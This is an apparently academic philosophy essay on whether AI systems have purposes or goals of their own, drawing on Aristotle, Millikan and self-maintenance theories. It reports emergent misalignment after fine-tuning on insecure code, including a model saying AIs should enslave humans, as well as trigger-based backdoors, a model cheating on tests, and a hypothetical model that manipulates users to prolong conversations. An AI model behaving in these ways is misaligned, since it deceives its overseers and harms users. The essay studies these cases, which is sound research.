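*Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021) argues that intentions matter for agency as well as for function. Popa discusses software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. She argues that this choice makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and that the software's workings don't fully explain it. AI systems can set their own sub-goals, but in her view these serve higher-level goals that people have set.

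Popa extends this to artificial life. Scientists might design synthetic organisms to reproduce because that is cheaper than building each generation from scratch. Their reproduction would then serve the research project, whereas an animal's reproduction has a biological explanation. She allows that an AI system can be an agent in a minimal sense if it behaves as if it had a goal, but attributes the goal to the people behind it.

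Popa's main concern is responsibility. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible for such learned behaviour. Popa replies that the robot was there to entertain the child, that entertainment shouldn't harm the child's health, and that the design and testing should have taken this into account.

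This seems right about responsibility, but it is a weaker guide to the system's goal. A woman may become a doctor only because her parents wanted her to, and still have her own goal of healing people. If Popa's synthetic organisms escaped and survived for a thousand generations after the project ended, the scientists' aims would explain why the first ones could reproduce but would hardly help predict what their descendants would do. It is also unclear which human goal to choose. The vacuum cleaner's developers wanted clean floors and chose to reward dust, so tracing its goal to them doesn't settle which of the two it is.

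### Ends and the means they require

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees that people impose the ends of AI systems from outside, and asks what follows once they have. He begins with Aristotle's contrast between natural things and artefacts. An acorn has within itself the source of its growth into an oak. The wood in a bed can burn or rot by its own nature, but it has no natural tendency to be a bed.

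Once a carpenter decides to make a bed, it has to be stable, roughly level and a suitable size. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what is necessary if a given end is to come about. Fourie uses it to explain *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues as means to something else. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are limited, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task, although nobody specified this as a goal.

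Fourie thinks that other instrumental goals arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and a quirk of the computer network can combine to produce behaviour that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for instance by shortening the periods over which systems plan, because they can't eliminate these goals as they would software bugs.

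The inference from what an end requires to what a system pursues is too quick. A delivery robot needs a charged battery to deliver parcels. A worker might plug it in every night, or the robot might have learned to drive to a charger because training runs with a flat battery earned less reward. Charging is necessary in both cases, but the robot's behaviour is directed at it only in the second. In the first, the worker provides what the robot needs, just as a carpenter makes a bed stable. Hypothetical necessity is therefore a good reason to look for an instrumental goal in a system, but the evidence that it has one must come from its training or behaviour.

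It may also be hard to say which end to start from. Fourie describes AI systems as nested artefacts, from computer hardware to trained models, commercial services and institutions, with each level serving as material for the next. People can impose a different end at each level, and these ends may conflict.

### What a developer publishes

Some developers publish statements of what they want their models to do. OpenAI's Model Spec is one of the most detailed. The 2025 versions describe an assistant that should be useful to users and developers within certain limits. They also say that it shouldn't pursue aims such as earning revenue for OpenAI, preserving itself or accumulating computing power as ends in themselves.

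A document like OpenAI's Model Spec is good evidence of a model's function, if functions depend on intentions. It gives users something close to a use plan and a standard for complaints. (European law also attaches consequences to a product's "intended purpose".) But OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec, so the document doesn't reliably describe how they behave. A customer who had read only the Model Spec would presumably have been surprised when METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks in June 2026.

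A company's purpose in making a model can also differ from the goal it wants the model to have. A private hospital may employ a doctor to earn fees and still want her to aim at her patients' health. The same could be true of OpenAI, which sells access to its models but states that the models shouldn't treat revenue as an end. So even when a company's statement is completely sincere, there are two purposes to distinguish, and training may have produced a goal that matches neither.

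If a developer uses a statement of a model's goal in training, the model might come to have that goal *because* of the statement. We would still have to test whether the training had worked, as a school has to test whether its pupils have learned the syllabus.

### Systems that keep themselves going

A rival tradition denies that makers and users can give a system ends of its own. A heart pumps blood, the blood feeds the body's cells, and some of those cells make up the heart. In 2009 the philosopher Matteo Mossio and two colleagues based an account of function on this kind of circular dependence. Roughly, a part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that in turn helps produce and maintain the part. They also required the organisation to have parts that contribute in different ways, which excludes a candle flame. The flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but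 it has no such differentiated parts.

On this *self-maintenance account*, purposes need neither a designer nor a line of ancestors, so even Swampman's heart could have a function. The account also explains why a thermostat's target temperature is someone else's goal rather than its own. The thermostat isn't harmed if the room cools from 20 degrees to 10, whereas a person whose body cooled by as much would probably die.

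Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde applied a similar idea to agency in the same year. Popa quotes their three conditions:

1. The system is a distinguishable entity, different from its environment.
2. It does something by itself in that environment.
3. It does so according to a certain goal or norm.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, including the third, a norm, because it will fall apart without food. Popa adopts the conditions for AI systems but allows the norm to come from people. Barandiaran and his colleagues tied the norm to the way a system sustains itself, which makes the third condition far harder for a machine to meet. Two people who accept the same three conditions could therefore disagree about whether a robot meets them in almost every case.

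In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms for it have different origins. They list Barandiaran and his colleagues among those who rely too much on stability, which seems a little harsh given the third condition. To draw stricter distinctions, they separate four properties that other writers often conflate.

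| Property | What the system must do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuild the structures that make its own processes possible | A cell replaces its worn-out enzymes |
| Goal-directedness | Favour what keeps it viable | A bacterium swims towards sugar |
| Agency | Adjust its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures | A squirrel stores nuts for the winter |
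| Open-endedness | Change what it can sense and do, and what counts as doing well | People take up farming |

The paper's title refers to the different speeds at which the parts of a living thing act, decay and regenerate. Cells may outlast most of the molecules inside them, so an observer can't tell from a snapshot whether something maintains itself. The observer has to watch long enough to see the parts wear out and find out what replaces them.

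López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the purpose of a hammer or thermostat is typically external, whereas an organism's purposes come from its own organisation. They treat this difference as one sign among several and don't claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine.

### A good of its own

Some philosophers connect self-maintenance to the idea that things can go well or badly for a system. Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, argued in the 1980s that every living thing has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage, even if it feels nothing. A drought is bad for an oak whether or not anybody wants the oak. Machines lack such a good, in his view, because their purposes derive from the people who built them. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly as follows:

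1. A system has ends of its own only if it has a good of its own.
2. A system that can't feel has a good of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence.
3. Current AI systems can't feel, and their activity doesn't keep them in existence.
4. So current AI systems have no ends of their own.

The second half of the third premise is fairly secure for language models. A file of weights doesn't fall apart when nobody runs it, and a company maintains the computers that store it. Whether any AI system can feel is much more controversial. The second premise is also open to doubt. In 2013 John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that if we explain an organism's good by its history of selection, then artefacts have a good too, because people select them for their effects. A defender of the premise can answer that the oak's good doesn't come from selection, but then has to explain why self-maintenance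 can give something a good when selection can't.

Something can serve another's purposes and still have a good of its own. A farmer breeds and trains a sheepdog to herd sheep, and the dog still does well or badly as a dog. So the fact that people impose ends on AI systems doesn't by itself show that the systems have no good of their own. That conclusion needs a further premise about what the systems lack.

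### Goals without upkeep

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would reject the first premise, at least if "ends" means goals. They hold that a state is a desire or a goal because of what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. A state that steers behaviour towards an outcome can therefore be a goal whatever the system is made of, and whether or not the outcome benefits the system. Self-maintenance would then be neither sufficient nor necessary for having goals.

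Self-maintenance isn't sufficient for having goals. The organs of a person in a deep coma go on maintaining one another, but she isn't trying to do anything. A defender of the self-maintenance account might reply that her body still has ends, such as staying at 37 degrees. The functionalist can agree, and add that her body has this end for the same reason that a thermostat has one.

A homing missile is a better counterexample than a hunger striker to the claim that only a self-maintaining system can have goals. No part of the missile maintains any other part, and it destroys itself by succeeding. Anyone who denies that it has a goal must mean more by "goal" than an outcome that its behaviour is directed at. The hunger striker's goal works against her survival, but she is still a self-maintaining system, and defenders of the claim don't say that every goal serves survival.

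Defenders probably do mean that. The pilot needs to know where the missile is heading, whether or not it has a good of its own. But to ask whether destroying a machine could be wrong for the machine's sake is to ask about that good, which we can't learn about from how the missile steers.

Part of the disagreement is empirical, however. Defenders can also argue that an animal's needs determine which of its goals comes first. A hungry cat stops playing and looks for food, whereas a machine without needs depends on somebody else to set its priorities. If so, machines that don't maintain themselves should be bad at setting priorities in new situations. Functionalists have no reason to expect this.

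### The vacuum cleaner

If purposes come from makers and users, the vacuum cleaner is for cleaning floors, because the company designed it for that and sold it with a plan for using it that way. It is for amusing the cat relative to the cat owner's plan, although on Houkes and Vermaas's theory she must have told somebody about the plan. Tipping over bins serves neither plan, so a customer can call it a defect. But the company's and the owner's intentions don't determine what the machine is aiming at.

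On the self-maintenance account, a robot vacuum cleaner has no ends of its own, even if it drives back to its dock whenever the battery runs low. Recharging resembles feeding, and the outside source of the electricity doesn't matter, because animals get their energy from outside too. But a cat uses food to rebuild the body with which it hunts, while the vacuum cleaner uses its charge only to run, and a person has to replace its brushes and battery when they wear out. If it ran out of charge, its owner could start it again a year later, whereas a cat that went without food for a year would be dead. Recharging therefore isn't self-maintenance in the relevant sense, though it may be evidence that a charged battery is another outcome the machine's behaviour is directed at. A machine that made and fitted its own brushes, batteries and circuits would be a much harder case.

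## Systems whose capacities are not fixed by their design

A robot vacuum cleaner can do only a few things, and its makers planned most of them. A large language model can draft contracts, fix bugs in software and play games that came out after its training ended, and its users keep finding more uses for it.

A single unplanned capacity does not undermine the argument from activity to goal. If an owner discovers that the vacuum cleaner can hold a door open, line 1 is still true, because the machine still characteristically sucks up dust. Line 1 is hard to support when no activity stands out, as may happen with a general-purpose model. We could choose a very general activity, such as producing text, but then line 3 becomes useless, because text can serve almost any end a person might have.

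A system's design can fail to fix its capacities in three ways, each of which affects the argument differently. Training may produce capacities that nobody intended, so there is no planned activity to write in line 1. The software and tools around a model may determine what it can do, so line 1 may describe the whole deployed system while line 2 describes only the model. Someone may also retrain the model after its release, so that the evidence for lines 1 to 3 comes from a system with different dispositions from the one in line 4.

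### Capacities that nobody aimed at

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. Its developers collect records of past loans, train a system to reproduce the known outcomes, and test it on records they held back. The bank sets the task first, and that task determines both the training and the test.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers of a general-purpose model start without a specific task. A language model forms internal representations of words as it learns to predict text, and it can use them for many other tasks. It is therefore not obvious what evaluators should test. They can test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but the scores are often only weakly related to success at real work.

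Developers may have intended some of these capacities in a general way. They may have wanted a model that could translate whatever people gave it, without ever thinking of Welsh recipes, just as a teacher who teaches a child to read wants her to be able to read anything, including a bus timetable the teacher has never seen. Other capacities are unplanned in a stronger sense, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to find the hidden answers to METR's tests. A plan to produce general competence explains both kinds equally well, so an observer can't tell from the plan which of them the model will use.

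### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends both on how many games a player solves and on how many actions the player uses compared with a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both results on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

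The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings are the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with the effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than its best score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the gain attributed to the newer model was due to the software around it.

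OpenAI had already investigated why Sol did so badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support it.

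We know that a smoke alarm's vents should be open because we know how people normally use one, so we can say that tape over the vents masks a capacity without removing it. There is no comparable agreement about Astra's normal use, since customers can put the same weights into harnesses with or without a good memory. We therefore can't assume that the Standard harness masks a capacity as the tape does, or that the higher score measures what Astra can really do. According to ARC Prize, one harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory features that its developer designed for it.

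In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. So a full description of the harness at the start would not have included everything the system could do an hour later.

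The harness may also affect whether a system seems to have a goal. Suppose a player in a game must fetch a key from the far side of the board and then return to a door. A model whose harness discards its plan after every move may wander off halfway, while the same model with its reasoning preserved comes back to the door after each interruption. A tester looking for persistence would find it only in the second case, so she should report which harness she used when she ascribes a goal, just as she would for a capacity.

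### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The harness experiments left the weights unchanged, but developers and customers can also change the weights after release by fine-tuning, and the effects can go far beyond the intended task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one such case, which they first reported in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

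Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as one would expect. But it also told users that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested to a bored user that expired medicines might make them feel woozy. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A judge model, also GPT-4o, scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones.

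As controls, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, for example to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The researchers suggest that the misaligned model responds to the apparent intention behind the training examples, since code with a hidden flaw looks malicious when nobody asked for the flaw.

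The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1 and almost no effect in some weaker models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that GPT-4o's rate falls from 20% to 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. In his experiments with a much smaller model, versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This is the opposite of what the explanation from intention predicts. However, his measurements of the first training step showed a small difference in the predicted direction, so the explanation may be right but incomplete.

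In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced emergent misalignment outside programming, by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and they produced it by reinforcement learning as well. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal states before the fine-tuning partly predict how it will answer afterwards.

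The fine-tuning seems to have changed mainly what GPT-4o tends to do rather than what it can do. The model could presumably have written a villain's lines beforehand. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so we can't conclude that the fine-tuning gave the model the goal of harming people. But someone who had inferred from months of conversations with the original model that it aimed to help its users would have had no reason to trust that inference after the fine-tuning.

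Such a change can be hard to notice. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A tester who never used the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the change either. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

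### Intended purpose in European law

Regulators can't wait for philosophers to decide what a general-purpose model is for. According to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Union's law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The definitions in European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces part of the law, reflect this division:

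- The *intended purpose* of an AI system is the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.
- The *performance* of a system is its ability to achieve that purpose.
- A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different things well, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

These definitions work well for the vacuum cleaner. According to its box and manual, it is for cleaning floors, so a tester knows what counts as good performance. The definition of a general-purpose model refers to what the model can do, so a model can qualify regardless of how its provider describes it.

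When a company builds a product on such a model and sells it for almost any use, the law still treats the product as a system with an intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, propose a way to deal with this difficulty. If a company presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, regulators would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promotes them.

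Suppose a company advertises an assistant for "all your office work" and an employer uses it to rank job applicants, a use in one of the law's high-risk areas. Under the draft guidelines, ranking applicants could belong to the assistant's intended purpose even if nobody at the company had thought of it. That seems a sensible way to allocate responsibility, because otherwise a company could avoid its duties by being vague. But "intended" then covers uses that the company should have foreseen and failed to exclude, so a purpose in this legal sense is weak evidence of what anyone intended, and even weaker evidence of the system's goals. The guidelines would not be binding. The duties for uses of this kind apply only from December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

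The law also covers changes to a system after its release. A "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, or that alters its intended purpose. Either can happen without the other. The employer could give the assistant a new purpose without changing its weights, and fine-tuning like Betley and colleagues' could alter its conduct while the manual stayed the same.

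### A function that depends on the context

Perhaps a general-purpose model does have one function, but of a higher order: to do whatever the context asks for. Ruth Millikan's theory shows how this could work. A chameleon's skin changes colour to match its background, so we can't say that its function is to be green or to be brown. Its function is *relational*, because it has to produce a colour that stands in a certain relation, matching, to something else. (Colour change may also be a signal to other chameleons, but the example ignores this.)

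When a chameleon climbs onto a leaf, the leaf becomes what Millikan calls the *adaptor*, and the mechanism that changes the chameleon's skin colour acquires the *adapted* function of producing green. On a pale blue towel, the mechanism acquires the adapted function of producing pale blue, even if none of the chameleon's ancestors was ever that colour. The resulting pattern, like an octopus's new skin pattern, has the derived function of hiding the animal.

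Justin Garson, whose own theory gives functions to whatever outlasts its competitors, finds it inelegant that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that don't reproduce and then introduces another distinction to give them functions. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that Millikan adds nothing artificial, because anyone who accepts relational functions has already accepted adapted ones. If a mechanism's function is to match the background, and the background is green, then its function on that occasion is to produce green.

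Roloff also explains which functions a product can inherit. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form corresponds to the location. The mechanism that produces the dance has several functions in sequence:

1. Produce a dance that corresponds to where the nectar is.
2. Make other bees fly there.
3. Bring in nectar.

If the nectar is to the southeast, this particular dance inherits the later functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar. It would not inherit a function that the mechanism performed independently of the dance. Roloff thinks that human concept formation is a far more flexible mechanism of the same kind. It can produce a concept of democracy in someone who has just heard of democracy, although democracies played no part in its evolution.

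This applies to a language model if its fine-tuning favoured answers that did whatever the user requested. When a user asks for a translation of a Welsh letter, the request is the adaptor, and translating the letter becomes the model's adapted function. The translation has the derived function of letting the user understand the letter. If the model summarises the letter instead, it malfunctions, like a chameleon that turns brown on a green leaf.

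Roloff accepts that a new trait can get its function in this way only if a mechanism that already has a suitable function produces it. Suppose the model can also guess a letter writer's age, and starts adding its guesses to translations when nobody asks for them. The relational function doesn't cover these guesses, so they have no function, however accurate they are.

On this account, a model's behaviour should follow the request, and the model shouldn't keep pursuing outcomes the request doesn't call for. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a problem for this prediction, because it used strategies that the tasks forbade. We could reply that training had favoured passing tests rather than fulfilling requests, but then we need to know which relation training selected for. The history of selection may fit several relations equally well, just as the frog's fits several descriptions of its prey. Betley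 and colleagues' training examples fit both "answer programming requests with insecure code" and "answer requests harmfully". If the second is the function, a model that gives a bored user dangerous advice is working properly.

### A tool for using tools

Aristotle had already described the hand as an organ with no fixed use. In *Parts of Animals*, he says that other animals each have one means of defence and can't exchange it for another, while humans can change theirs because they have hands. A hand can serve as a claw, a horn, a spear or a sword, since it can hold any of these. He calls it a tool for using tools, and adds that humans were given hands because they were intelligent enough to use them.

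A defender of the inference can say that something with open-ended uses can still have a definite function. The hand's function is to grasp, however many things people do by grasping, and a hand that can't close is defective whatever its owner uses it for. By the same reasoning, a model that can't follow a simple sentence is defective for every user.

The comparison makes line 1 defensible, but not the conclusion. We can't learn a hand's own goal by watching it grip a knife, because the person decides whether to use the knife to cut bread or to kill. If a model were a tool of this kind, its conduct would depend only on what its users wanted. But a hand doesn't resist its owner or act unasked, and Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models did both. They typically kept refusing explicitly harmful requests but gave harmful advice to people who had asked for something innocent.

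Aristotle also applied the comparison to the mind in *On the Soul*, where he says that the intellect relates to the forms of things rather as the hand relates to tools, because it can think about anything. Yet he thought that human beings have a characteristic activity, living by reason. So we might say that an advanced model's characteristic activity is reasoning, and that it malfunctions when it reasons badly. On this view, we would expect a model to find new means when the usual ones fail, as Astra did when it wrote programs to predict the guards' patrols, but we couldn't predict which ends it will reason towards. Like medicine in Aristotle's account, reasoning is a capacity for opposite results, so something else must determine how the model uses it.

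### The system or the role

The goal may instead belong to the whole system rather than to the model within it. The hotel's booking agent characteristically changes reservations, even if the model that the hotel chain rents has no similar characteristic activity. For neural networks, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of a model and other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

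A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that other components of the system had elicited the behaviour. If goals also belong to the whole system, replacing the harness around the model should change the goal, and moving the model's weights to another product should not transfer it. Malfunction is then easy to define, because the deployed system has a job that it can fail to do.

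The harness comparison suggests that this view is often right about capacities, but it can't be entirely right about dispositions. Betley and colleagues changed only the model's weights, and its behavior changed across questions unrelated to the training task. A company that used their model in its booking agent would not fix the problem by rewriting the agent's job description.

On one version of this reply, the goals belong to the role that a model plays. In a 2023 article on role play, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, and gave the example of a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. But if the player asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier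 answers. It never had a particular object in mind. A character's goals could likewise consist only in the chatbot's continuing to play that character.

Research on the misaligned models gives this some support. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal states that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential direction corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Pushing the original model's states in that direction made it misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model's states the other way suppressed the misalignment. References to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy", also appeared in the written reasoning of some models they trained to give bad answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that similar features control misalignment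 in four other models. So fine-tuning on insecure code may cause misalignment partly by changing which character the model plays.

Vetter and colleagues traced the features to web pages about villains and domination, but fine-tuning a model on those pages didn't reliably make it misaligned. Fine-tuning on requests and answers derived from the same material did. It seems to matter whether the model learns to answer *as* such a character or only to continue texts about one.

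Nadaf removed from his model's internal states a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When he did this throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the character can change while the trained skill stays the same.

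If goals belong to roles, they should change with the character, while the model's skills remain much the same. A model can then malfunction either by playing its character badly or by playing the wrong character. An actor cast as the doctor may give a convincing performance as the murderer, and a misaligned chatbot may likewise play its character perfectly when the company that deployed it wanted a different one. A character can still do real harm. If it is in charge of a company's files, for example, it can decide to delete them, and will succeed if the harness lets it. Something in the weights also makes one role more likely than another, so an investigator who has identified the character still has to find out why the model plays it.

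### No single purpose

The remaining reply is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues write that such systems "lack a shared purpose", and recommend that regulators concentrate on particular uses and their effects. A model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content, and one that drafts legal documents may invent cases or reveal a client's secrets. Any standard that covers both may be too general to be useful.

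On this view, we should expect a list of separate purposes to describe a model's uses better than any single purpose does, and a good score in one use should be only weak evidence about another. The model can still malfunction relative to a particular use, because the story writer and the lawyer each give it a deployment function. A sentence describing a court case that never happened could be a success for the story writer and a failure for the lawyer. Yet some failures seem to be malfunctions whatever the use. If damage to the weights made a model produce nothing but repeated commas, we could call it broken without asking what its users wanted. The view can explain this as a failure at all of the model's purposes at once, which doesn't require the model to have a purpose of its own.

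This is a plausible view of what general-purpose models are for, and it avoids the need to find one activity for line 1. But a system without a single purpose can still have a goal. A model might work as a translator, a maths tutor and a booking agent, and in each job find ways to keep people talking to it for longer. It withholds the last paragraph of a letter, gives hints that lead to more questions and asks hotel guests to confirm their bookings three times. None of its purposes includes prolonging conversations, and each trick on its own might look like a minor fault. If a comparison of the three jobs showed the same effect, and the model found new tricks when its developers blocked the old ones, there would be good evidence that its behaviour was directed at keeping people talking.
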